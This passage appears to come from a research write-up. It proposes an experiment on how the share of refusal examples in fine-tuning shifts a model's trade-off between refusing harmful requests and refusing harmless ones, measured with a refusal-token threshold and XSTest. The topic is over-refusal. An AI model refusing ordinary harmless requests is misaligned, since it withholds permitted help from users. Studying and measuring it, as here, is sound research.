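| Keeping refusals rare during fine-tuning produces better features | No test with frozen features and a refitted head |

Refusal tokens would make the missing tests fairly easy to run. A developer could fine-tune three copies of a model on the same set of distinct examples, for the same number of updates, with refusals making up 1%, 10% and 50% of the training draws. For each copy, the developer would vary the threshold on the refusal token and plot the share of harmful requests refused against the share of harmless ones refused. If the three curves coincide, the proportion of refusals in training has changed only the threshold.

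If the curves differ, the developer can use the freeze-and-refit test to check whether the features have changed. Both tests would need far more harmless requests than XSTest contains, because one refusal among its 250 safe prompts already gives a refusal rate of 0.4%.
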